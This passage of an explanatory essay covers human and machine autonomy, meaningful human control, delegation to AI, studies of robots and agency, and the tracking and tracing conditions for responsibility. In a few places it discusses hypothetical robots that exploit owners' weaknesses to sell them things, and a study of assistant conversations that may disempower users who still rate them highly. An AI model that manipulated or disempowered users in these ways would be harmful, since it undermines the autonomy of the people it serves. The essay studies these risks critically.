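# Can automated systems enhance human autonomy under meaningful human control?

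## What do human autonomy, machine autonomy and meaningful human control mean?

Autonomy means self-rule. The ancient Greeks used the word for cities that governed themselves, philosophers from Kant onwards applied it to persons, and engineers now apply it to machines. Automated systems are now used in driving, medicine, warfare and police work, which raises the question of how machines that act by themselves affect people's self-rule. Many people assume that handing a decision to a machine takes it away from a person. Some philosophers reply that a machine acting by itself can make people more self-governing, provided they keep meaningful control of it. Others give priority to responsibility and argue that the more an organisation automates, the stricter the standard it ought to meet.

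Much of the difficulty in this debate comes from its terms. Philosophers mean much more by a person's "autonomy" than engineers mean by a machine's. Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" and deliberately left its meaning open.

### Human autonomy

Human autonomy is the extent to which a person can govern her life by her own values and choices, with worthwhile options to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's wishes are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. A person can also be autonomous in some parts of her life but not others. For example, an addicted smoker may run the rest of her life well but be unable to control her smoking.

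Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, draws on several philosophical traditions for an account with three main ingredients: competence, authenticity and options.

Competence requires both skills and attitudes. A competent person can reflect on her values, set herself goals and imagine living differently. Formosa also includes self-respect and self-trust, since someone who does not believe she can carry out her own decisions will struggle to govern herself by them. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, set a standard that adults can generally meet, and they distinguish having the capacity from being able to use it. A hostage, for example, still has the capacity but cannot exercise it in her situation.

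Authenticity concerns where a person's values and desires come from. Rubel and colleagues give the example of an employer who wants an employee to work unpaid overtime. He might threaten to dismiss her, or he might lie and tell her that the firm will fail without the extra hours. In both cases she works the hours because she really wants to keep her job or save the firm, but her choice is not autonomous because a threat or a lie produced it. A firm might also keep passing over an employee for promotion because she is so useful where she is, until she comes to think that the management jobs are not very attractive anyway. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her, but she has adjusted her desires to fit the options available to her. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference.

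Options matter because a person can be competent and undeceived and still have little of importance to decide. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example in 1986 of a man stuck alone in a dark pit, who can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear now or a little later. His mind works and his wishes are his own, but he lacks autonomy because none of his choices makes any difference to how his life goes.

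Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that the man in the pit fell in by bad luck, without anyone tricking or forcing him, and concludes that circumstances can take autonomy away just as other people can. If the man could scratch his right ear too, he would have more options but no more control over his life. For Wall, the quality of the options matters as well as their number and variety. Quality depends on whether the options engage the person who has them and whether they are actually worth having. An extra option can even do harm if it is so enticing that it draws people away from plans they care about. Rubel and colleagues, following Raz, add the case of a woman who has plenty of choices but, like the man in the pit, is not the author of her life, because every choice is about staying alive.

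Wall also imagines a person who has the life she would have picked, although she never had a choice of any other. On Wall's view, her life still lacks something, because she played no part in shaping it. Formosa makes the related point that people need some say in how they carry out their choices, as well as in what they choose, and that they need to be free of excessive oversight while they do so.

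### Procedural and substantive theories

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous. Procedural theorists look only at how the person arrived at it, not at what she values. The best-known procedural account draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a drink or a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A reluctant addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that want, so on this account he does not act autonomously when he takes it. Someone who practises the piano and is glad to want to practise acts autonomously. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and later writers adopted the structure as a model of autonomy. Other procedural theorists apply different tests. John Christman, for example, would ask whether a person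 could still accept her values as part of who she is after reflecting at length on how she came by them.

This approach has difficulty with desires shaped by an oppressive upbringing. Formosa uses the familiar example of a 1950s housewife who believes that a wife should be subservient to her husband. She wants to obey him and wants to have that desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Critics are reluctant to call her self-governing, because the upbringing that gave her the belief also left her unable to see what is wrong with it. Reflecting on her desires does not help if the same upbringing shaped how she reflects. One could require a further check on that reflection, but that check would need checking too, and it is hard to say where this should stop.

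Substantive theorists therefore hold that autonomy depends partly on what a person chooses. On some Kantian versions, a person acts autonomously only when she acts from regard for the dignity of all rational beings, including herself, and the housewife's norms are incompatible with that. Marina Oshana, whose work Rubel and colleagues discuss, looks instead at what a person's way of life leaves her able to do. Her "angel of the house" has chosen a deferential marriage after thinking about it, finds it wholly gratifying and does not believe herself inferior. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because she has no say over the family's money or other large decisions and has none of the skills she would need to change her situation. Oshana considers a second woman autonomous, a successful professional with money and independence, even though she longs to live as the angel does and her life conflicts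 with her own deepest values.

The drawback of a substantive theory is that somebody has to say which values or ways of life qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the word "autonomous" may then cover only the lives that a particular theorist finds acceptable. In practice the two camps agree more often than their definitions suggest. Christman, too, would say that a woman raised in oppressive circumstances lacks autonomy, because she would probably feel alienated from her values if she examined them properly. Rubel and colleagues keep both kinds of condition and decline to choose between the theories. This is probably enough for assessing how a machine affects people's autonomy, though the dispute can still matter where people have grown used to a system that limits them and report that they do not mind it.

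### Machine autonomy and the loop

Machine autonomy is a much thinner concept than human autonomy. It is a machine's capacity to carry out a complex task in a changing environment without human input at the time. People still write the program, choose the goal and switch the machine on, but they don't have to do anything while it runs. Nobody asks whether the machine's goals are authentically its own. Worries about manipulation and surveillance apply only to people, as Formosa notes, and so does the duty to ask for consent. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and denies that today's autonomous systems make decisions at all. On this view, they execute processes, and talk of a machine's "decisions" is loose but useful as long as nobody takes it literally.

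Machine autonomy comes in degrees, and it grows with the range of things a machine can respond to and the range of conditions in which it can work unaided. Wood's example is an office thermostat. A plain one compares the air temperature with the temperature someone has set and turns the heating up or down, and one could fairly call it automatic rather than autonomous. A smart one might have sensors that estimate how warm its owner feels, and a learning program that accounts for her clothes and the sun through the window. It would then adjust the heating in response to many things at once, in ways the owner could not always follow.

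Writers on automation describe a person's role by where she stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. Suppose the smart thermostat has just calculated that the office should be two degrees cooler.

- **In the loop:** a human must approve each action. The thermostat displays its suggestion and waits. If the owner does not press the button, the temperature stays where it is.
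- **On the loop:** a human can override the system as it acts. The thermostat turns the heating down by itself, and the owner can turn it back up whenever she likes.
- **Off the loop:** a human can do neither once the system is running. The owner sets the thermostat early in the morning, the panel locks, and for the rest of the day the heating follows the program whatever she thinks of it.

The device is the same each time, and only the arrangement around it differs. A plain thermostat behind a locked cover would also be off the loop, so being off the loop doesn't show that a system is sophisticated. Writers also use these terms differently. Formosa uses "out of the loop" where Wood uses "off the loop". Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, say a human is in the loop when she can intervene and on the loop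 when she has oversight. Under their definitions, the owner who can turn the heating back up would be in the loop rather than on it.

### Meaningful human control

A person can be in the loop and still control very little. If the owner of the thermostat approves every suggestion without reading it, her approval makes no difference to the temperature. This hardly matters for heating, but the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons, where it matters a great deal.

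In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons to centre on a robust definition of meaningful human control "over individual attacks". By Wood's account, this was the first use of the term. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, sets out the two premises behind the concept. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

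Roff and Moyes explain the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a definition, which governments and others would have to work out together. They left open whether the human should control the weapon itself or the wider situation in which it is used, and how far away the human could be in distance or time. This openness helped people with different views talk to one another, but it gave engineers little guidance on what to build. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven still complained that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. Their own theory has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, requires that its outcomes can be traced back to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

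Broadly, people have meaningful human control of a system when they control it well enough that its behaviour responds to human reasons and others can fairly hold them responsible for what it does. Without such control, there could be a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Wood finds that the term has since spread beyond weapons to work on medicine, self-driving vehicles and the use of artificial intelligence in general, including in public services such as policing. Diplomats have adopted other wording. By 2025 the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US Department of Defense uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood suspects that some states found the older term too political,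 but does not think they have given up the idea behind it. In 2025 an international commission on military AI also described the new wording as the latest in a series of terms descended from meaningful human control.

### The operator, the deployer and the person affected

The terms "human autonomy" and "human control" don't specify which human. This seems not to matter when the thermostat's owner is alone in her office, because she chose the device, operates it and feels its effects. But in Wood's example, she has a visitor, a colleague with a medical condition who may fall ill in a cold room. The smart thermostat lowers the temperature to suit the owner, who is wearing a thick sweater, and the colleague bears the consequences despite having had no part in choosing or setting the device.

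The operator works with a system. The deployer is the person or, more often, the organisation that decides to use it. The person affected is anyone who is the subject of its output or experiences its consequences. Larger systems usually have many people in these roles. Porter and colleagues describe an imagined robo-taxi service in a city centre and list passengers, pedestrians, local residents, workers, the manufacturer, the company running the service and the city council, each with their own benefits and risks. The company running the service is the deployer. An employee who monitors the cars from a control room would be an operator, and passengers, pedestrians and residents are among the persons affected.

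A system may raise or lower the autonomy of anyone it affects. A passenger who has trouble getting about can go to more places. But when she is alone in the car at night, it may stop to pick up a group of drunk men she would not have let in. Residents on low incomes may have to go further for transport they can afford, and human taxi drivers may lose their work. The operator in the control room may be freed from a tiring driving job, or may be left with a job that requires no judgement. A deployer is an organisation, so the human autonomy at stake is that of the people who run it. They can offer a service they otherwise couldn't, but may have less say over it if it depends on software that only a supplier understands.

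Gains for one of these people do not automatically make up for losses to another. Porter and colleagues call for describing the constraints on each group separately before judging whether the overall distribution is fair. In police work, the operator is an officer, the deployer is a police force, and the person affected may be a suspect, who usually has no say in whether the system is used.

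## Does giving a machine more autonomy take autonomy away from people?

On the zero-sum view, giving a machine more autonomy takes autonomy away from people, because every decision the machine makes is one that a person no longer makes. Formosa finds this view in Floridi and Cowls's *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), which compares six sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The paper's argument is more cautious than this view and ends with a practical rule about delegation.

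### Deciding to delegate

The argument has four steps:

1. People who adopt AI willingly hand over some of their power to make decisions.
2. Protecting human autonomy therefore means striking a balance between the decisions people keep and the decisions they delegate.
3. As machines become more autonomous, the balance may tip too far, and human autonomy may suffer.
4. People should therefore keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves, and they should be able to take back any decision they have delegated.

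Floridi and Cowls call this power "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. Their example is a pilot who may leave the flying to the autopilot if there is an overriding reason, such as better performance, but can always turn it off and regain full control. They add that people need to know how the machine would act in their place. A pilot who doesn't know what the autopilot does in a storm can't easily judge whether to leave it on.

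Floridi and Cowls write only that human autonomy *may* suffer. Their argument supports a strict zero-sum view only if a person's autonomy depends on how many decisions she makes, and delegating one of them changes nothing else in her life. They claim neither, and elsewhere they reject the zero-sum view. In an earlier paper, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, Cowls and Floridi write that the agency people enjoy and the agency they delegate to machines are not in a zero-sum relationship. The same sentence appears in *AI4People* (2018), a set of policy recommendations for Europe by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues. Both papers also contain a version of the decide-to-delegate argument, so Floridi and Cowls evidently saw no conflict between that argument and rejecting the zero-sum view.

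The statements are compatible because one concerns control over a single decision and the other concerns agency in the broader sense of what people are able to do. People and machines have to divide control over a decision, so at a given moment either the pilot or the autopilot is holding the altitude. But the total amount of agency people have can increase. Floridi and colleagues compare AI to engines, and to the washing machine, which freed people, and women in particular, from domestic drudgery. The owner of a washing machine has less control over how her clothes get clean and more over the rest of her day. The decide-to-delegate rule is a safeguard that lets people benefit from delegation while keeping the ability to withdraw from it.

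### Corti, Sally and Sam

Formosa begins with a case that seems to support the zero-sum view. Corti is an AI system that listens to emergency calls, analyses the caller's breathing and speech, and warns the human operator if the caller may be at risk of a heart attack. The operator decides how to respond to the warning. Suppose the emergency service lets Corti send ambulances by itself and gives the operator no way to intervene. Corti can then act unaided in more situations, and the operator no longer makes an important decision.

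It is less clear how much autonomy the operator has lost. Human autonomy is about governing one's own life, and whether to send an ambulance to a stranger is not a decision about the operator's life. She loses autonomy to the extent that she values using her judgement at work. The caller never had the power to make that decision and had no say in how the service works.

Formosa then introduces Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself. She would like to drink tea while she reads her novel, but she cannot make it. Once she has a robot, she can ask it for tea and keep reading. The robot makes many small decisions without her, such as how to cross the room without spilling the tea or stepping on the cat's tail. A robot with no autonomy would be a remote-controlled device, and Sally would have to steer it to the kitchen and back. That would give her more control over the robot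 but less autonomy, because she would spend her time steering when she wants to read.

Sam is a businessman whose robot acts without waiting for instructions. It checks his schedule, picks out a shirt and tie for a meeting that morning, and brings them to him when he needs to get dressed. It also orders a taxi that gets him to the meeting five minutes early, as he prefers. Sam uses the time he saves to read documents for the meeting. Sally's robot carries out a goal she sets, whereas Sam's robot sets some minor goals on his behalf. Formosa argues that in each case both the machine and the person have more autonomy.

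Sam did lose the choice of tie, as a defender of the zero-sum view could point out, but he received something else in exchange, and accepting that means giving up the claim that the sum is zero. Sally's case is even harder to fit into the view, because she gave nothing up. Before the robot arrived, she had no decisions to make about the route to the kitchen. Formosa admits that much simpler technology, such as a walking aid, can also give people options they lacked. The robot's autonomy matters because it lets Sally have her tea without putting down her book.

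### How robots could increase or reduce autonomy

Formosa writes about social robots, which talk with people and seem to express and recognise emotions. He describes three ways they could increase their users' autonomy and five ways they could reduce it. Other kinds of AI would have some of the same effects.

Robots can give people more worthwhile things to do, as Sally's and Sam's do, but they can also take such things away. A robot might decide whether to tell its owner about a phone call, or whether to accept a meeting, based on its own estimate of the other person's importance. More drastically, it might choose whom she dates or which school her child attends. Formosa counts these as losses of autonomy, even if the owner agreed to the arrangement and the robot chooses well, because she has less control over important parts of her life.

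Robots can also affect how competent people are at governing themselves. An owner might use the time a robot frees up to read a book on critical reasoning, or the robot might strengthen her trust in herself by encouraging her. Evidence for the second benefit is limited. Formosa cites a systematic review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies, but some indications that the robots reduced agitation, anxiety and loneliness. An owner who lets a robot make most of her decisions also gets less practice at making them, and may lose both skill and confidence as a result. If she mostly spends time with robots that require nothing in return, she may also get worse at the give and take of human relationships.

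A robot could support its owner's authenticity by helping her reflect, for example by setting out the arguments for and against a choice or pointing out a likely bias in her reasoning. It could also detect that she is very upset and refuse to carry out a drastic command until she has had time to calm down. But if the robot sends data to its manufacturer, she may feel watched and censor herself. It could also exploit her weaknesses to sell her things. Formosa worries more about influences that people don't notice than about those that prompt them to think.

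However, the robot that refuses a command overrules its owner as well as prompting her to think. This is easier to reconcile with her autonomy if she set up the delay herself at a calmer moment. Floridi and colleagues defend "self-nudging" on these grounds and compare it to setting an alarm clock. They consider it the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy, so their view would rule out some well-meant interventions that Formosa allows.

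The remaining two dangers have no matching benefit on Formosa's list. One is that autonomy becomes more vulnerable. Sally might otherwise have depended on friends and family, but she now depends on a profit-seeking company and a machine that could malfunction after a software update. People who can't afford a robot would miss the benefits. The other danger is disrespect. If a robot detects that its owner is depressed and uses this to sell her an upgrade, it treats her as a mere means to somebody else's ends. Formosa regards this as bad in itself, apart from any effect on her abilities. He also suspects there is something disrespectful about any robot that appears to have feelings it lacks.

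### Who decides which choices matter less?

Formosa's reply to the zero-sum view works only if people hand over their less important choices and keep the more important ones. Floridi and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they seek to protect human choice "at least for significant decisions". Neither paper offers a test for which decisions are significant.

In Formosa's examples, Sally and Sam rank for themselves which choices matter to them. Sam doesn't care about choosing his tie, so his robot chooses it for him. But a robot that doesn't wait for instructions has to estimate which choices its owner would be glad to lose. With a slightly different estimate, Sam's robot would start screening his phone calls, which Formosa counts as a loss. A colleague who enjoys dressing well would lose something if a robot chose his tie. The robot's software produces these estimates, so its manufacturer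 does part of the ranking, and may well profit when customers delegate more.

People also disagree a great deal about what they would hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about nine tasks, each from a different area of life. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Average ratings ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel, which fits the idea that people keep back what matters most to them. Answers could also differ widely within a single area. For personal finance, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Any default a manufacturer chose would therefore be far from what many of its customers want.

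The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people delegate according to importance. Respondents' ratings of how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity did not independently predict how much they would delegate, but their trust in the AI did. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. These results call for caution because the analysis held trust constant, and people may trust AI less with the things that matter most to them. Respondents were also answering questions about imagined systems. Still, the results suggest that people may hand over a choice they care about simply because a machine seems good at making it.

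Floridi and colleagues recommend that the public help decide which tasks AI should never perform. This makes sense for decisions institutions make about people, such as whether to grant parole or credit. It would not help with Sam's tie, because there is no reason his ranking should match the majority's.

Judging choices one at a time can also obscure their combined effect. What to wear, what to eat, when to leave and how to answer a message are all minor decisions, but someone who delegates all of them has handed over a large part of her day. Formosa advises users to consider how often they delegate as well as how significant each choice is. Floridi and colleagues similarly warn that harms may build up and become entrenched as people delegate more functions.

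Finally, the time a machine saves does not necessarily go to the person who delegated the task. Formosa's example stipulates that Sam wants to read his documents. But suppose Sam's employer gives every employee the same robot and then schedules the first meeting half an hour earlier. Sam has delegated just as many choices but has no more time of his own. The same could happen to police officers who leave their paperwork to a machine. Saved time adds to a person's autonomy only if she controls how she spends it and has something worthwhile to spend it on.

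### Machines and relationships

The examples of Sally, Sam and their robots seem to leave out other people. Philosophers who hold a relational view of autonomy object to thinking about autonomy this way. They argue that people develop their values and their ability to reflect through relationships with others, and continue to rely on those relationships when they make decisions. On this view, outside influence is a normal part of autonomy, and the difficulty is telling supportive influence from harmful influence. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) asks whether a machine could be a supportive influence.

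They use the example of a person deciding whether to buy health insurance for the next ten years. She gives each possible outcome a number that represents how much she would like it, and thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives an expected value for each option. With her own estimate, she should go without insurance. But people are bad at judging risks and tend to give too little weight to the future. Suppose an interactive chart convinces her that the risk is really 60%. The premium plan then comes out best:

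| Option | Value if she has health problems | Value if she stays healthy | Expected value at 20% risk | Expected value at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The machine has changed her decision but arguably made her more autonomous, because she now acts on her own values with a better understanding of the facts. Kempt and colleagues contrast this with removing options, attaching rewards or penalties to them, or filling in the whole table from a profile of the user. In the last case, the machine has replaced her as the decision-maker.

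This test is more useful than asking whether a choice is important, because it also applies to the large decisions that Formosa would not want people to hand over. It is harder to apply when the machine helps with the values as well as the probabilities. Kempt and colleagues want to correct people's tendency to undervalue their future health, and a program that does this changes how much the user cares about her future health. It may be hard, even for her, to tell whether the program has helped her see what she really values or has replaced her values with different ones.

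They also describe a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community. She is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her family or most of her friends because she fears they would reject her. A chatbot gives her information about clinics and safety, helps her with financial planning, and lets her think through what she wants. Here the people around her restrict her autonomy and the machine adds to it, which is the opposite of what one would expect on the zero-sum view.

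Kempt and colleagues recommend using machines to support and extend human relationships, but not to automate them. Unlike a friend, a chatbot matches what the user types with patterns from other people's data and makes no judgement about her character. It has no interests of its own, and nobody can sensibly blame it for bad advice. Their recommendation is hard to apply to the pregnant woman, who turns to the chatbot because she has nobody else to ask.

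### What people report

Researchers have begun to measure how working with robots affects people's autonomy. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found only 22 suitable studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Most used questionnaires about how free or in control people felt. Several measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. They asked people to judge the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when the action is voluntary.

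The results were mixed. In two experiments, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone, but Chinese hospitality workers whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy. A study of industrial robots found that they reduced workers' autonomy in repetitive, monotonous work but had positive effects where the work involved social tasks or computers. In another survey, workers reported more autonomy when a robot helped them as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all. Glawe and colleagues sorted the factors that researchers had examined, such as how a robot communicates and how human it looks, into five groups and found no clear trend in any of them. These findings count against the view that giving a machine more autonomy always takes autonomy away from people, but they don't support a general claim that robots make people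 more autonomous either.

A small study from 2025 helps to explain why results might vary so much. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university to imagine using four versions of a household robot and to rate their sense of agency with each. From the answers they built a statistical model, which predicts the following ratings out of 5:

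| Who controls the robot | Does it act by itself? | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user, by remote control | No | 3.4 |
| The user, who teaches it by demonstration | Yes | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer, who programmed it | Yes | 1.5 |
| A hired professional, by remote control | No | 1.4 |

People felt less in control when the robot they had taught acted by itself than when they steered it. They felt least in control when somebody else was in charge, with no significant difference between a manufacturer's program and a hired professional with a remote control. The professional's robot had no autonomy, so machine autonomy cannot explain why users felt less in control in that case. Participants seem to have minded losing control to other people more than losing it to the robot.

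Yang and colleagues also told participants that they could take control of the robot that learned from its user if they were unhappy with it, but gave no such assurance about the manufacturer's robot. Part of the difference between 2.5 and 1.5 may therefore come from being able to take a decision back, which is what Floridi and Cowls recommend. Preferences also depended on the stakes. Participants were happy to let a robot water plants or fetch the mail by itself, but most wanted to steer it themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. The study had few participants, all under 35, and none used a real robot, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

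Wheeler and colleagues found a similar wish to delegate within limits when they asked people to describe in their own words how an AI agent should help them. In about a quarter of the answers, people asked both for an AI that carries out the task and for one that works alongside the user. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but ask for approval before confirming it. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. Most people may have assumed they would stay in charge, or they may not have thought about it.

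### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how autonomous people feel, and people can be wrong about how autonomous they are. The contented housewife who believes she ought to obey her husband would score high on many autonomy questionnaires. Someone whose robot filters her messages without telling her may feel perfectly free because she doesn't know what she is missing. People can also underestimate their autonomy. Sally might feel less in control of a robot that finds its own way to the kitchen, yet have more control over her afternoon.

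Users' own reports may not show whether an AI assistant is reducing their autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant for signs that they might disempower users, leaving them less in control of their own judgements and actions. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to conversations in general. The ratings reflect only what users thought at the time, and the study's measure of potential harm doesn't prove that harm occurred. But a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could reduce its users' autonomy even as they reported being satisfied.

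Researchers can study actual autonomy by testing what people can still do without the machine after using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which 168 people worked through reading comprehension problems, 85 of them with help from an AI at first. Nobody had help on the last three problems. The people who had used the AI solved 76% of these on average, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

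These people may not have lost a skill. They took the test right after the help stopped, and some may have been put off by having to work harder. The experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts, or whether it extends from reading passages to making decisions about one's life. Glawe and colleagues found almost no research on robots that could answer such questions, because most studies looked at short tasks and very few followed people over time. Yet the losses Formosa worries about, in skill and self-trust, would develop over months or years.

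If people lose skills by delegating tasks, the decide-to-delegate rule protects them less. The pilot in Floridi and Cowls's example can turn off the autopilot at any time, but this protects her autonomy only if she can still fly the aircraft. Floridi and colleagues mention aviation and medical diagnosis as fields where a loss of skill would be dangerous if the AI failed. Keeping delegation reversible may therefore require people to keep practising the tasks they delegate, which would use up some of the time that delegation saves.

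## What makes human control meaningful?

A pilot who can no longer fly has the authority to take over from the autopilot but not the ability. The same problem can arise wherever an organisation assigns a person to oversee a machine and calls this human control.

Suppose an ambulance service has more emergency calls than ambulances. Software ranks the waiting calls by urgency, and a dispatcher must click "confirm" before an ambulance leaves. This step does not give her meaningful control if she sees only a list of case numbers and has not heard the calls, because she cannot tell a good ranking from a bad one. It also fails to do so if she has heard the calls but "confirm" is the only button on the screen, or if she has the information and a second button but only three seconds to choose between them.

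Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue for similar reasons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being present, or even helping to cause the outcome, is not enough to give a person control of a process. They add that she may influence one part of the process but not other parts that matter more morally. For example, the dispatcher might choose which crew to send but not which patient gets a crew.

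It would be unfair to blame this dispatcher if a patient died, and a court might not convict her. Some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Her employer cannot give her these by naming her as the responsible person.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on the philosophical debate about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible for their actions only if their decisions escape the ordinary influence of biology, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action that has these ordinary causes, provided she controls it in the right way. Compatibilism is a useful starting point for thinking about machines because, if responsibility does not require escaping ordinary causes,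 handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove a person's responsibility.

In 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control." A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led her to act responds to reasons and is her own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for acting differently and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that she ought to go out and help a person in the street, but her phobia may prevent her from leaving the house. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, because if responsibility required responding to every good reason, nobody would be responsible for doing wrong.

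The mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons reliably, but the mechanism behind her responses belongs to somebody else. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she chose to decide that way.

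The coin is outside her head, but it is still part of how she makes her decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to automated systems, treating a system, together with the people and procedures around it, as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the whole arrangement and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

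### Tracking and tracing

To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to both the relevant people's moral reasons and the relevant facts about the world. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one of their examples, a viewer watches Roger Federer come close to beating Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of the previous year's final, which Federer won. She sees him win, concludes that he is champion and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

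Nozick argues that someone who knows a fact would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A similar test shows whether a machine gives the right answers for the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs were in snow and the huskies were not, so the program had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking also requires the system to behave differently if the relevant people's reasons change. The system need not be perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

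The tracing condition starts from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person. With an automated system, it may trace back to a designer, a manager or an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

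### Three ambulance services

Suppose three ambulance services use software to rank waiting calls, and their dispatchers send each free ambulance to the call at the top of the list.

The first service meets both conditions. Its medical director wants ambulances to reach the people in most danger first, and the software ranks calls by signs such as breathing, consciousness and bleeding. She tests it by changing one detail at a time in recorded calls. A call moves up if the patient stops breathing, but not if the caller says the same words in a calmer voice or a different accent. During a heatwave she decides to give more priority to older people who live alone, and the ranking changes accordingly. She knows that the software does badly when callers speak little English, so she sends those calls to a member of staff. If the ranking goes wrong, she expects to answer to the patient's family.

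The second service fails on tracking only. Its software learned from old calls, in which most reports of cardiac arrest came from landlines because the patients were older people at home, so it moves landline calls up the list. This is often right, but when a man of forty collapses in a park and a passer-by calls from a mobile phone, he waits too long. The medical director found the fault in testing, asked the supplier to repair it, and accepted responsibility for keeping the software running in the meantime. The tracing condition therefore holds, but the software does not respond to the reason she cares about, the patient's level of danger.

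The third service fails only on tracing. Its software is as good as the first service's, and callers have received the same treatment so far. But the supplier's engineers know that the software's accuracy drops sharply when the sound quality is poor, and they assume that the ambulance service is responsible for how it uses the product. The service's managers accept that responsibility, but they cannot understand the software's limits because the supplier has kept its test results secret and told them that the software works on any call. As a result, nobody in either group both understands the limits and feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and call it a responsibility gap.

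Tracing therefore serves to prevent harm as well as to assign blame afterwards. Nobody at the third service will make other arrangements before a storm damages the phone network. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

The first and third services could be running identical software, so nobody can establish meaningful control by inspecting the software alone. The third service needs the test results and some training, whereas the second needs better software, or its staff could assess all calls from mobile phones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it has a separate lane.

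### From conditions to design

An engineer who wants to meet these conditions still has to work out what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that a system should have. They illustrate the properties with automated vehicles and with a hiring system that scores video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice.

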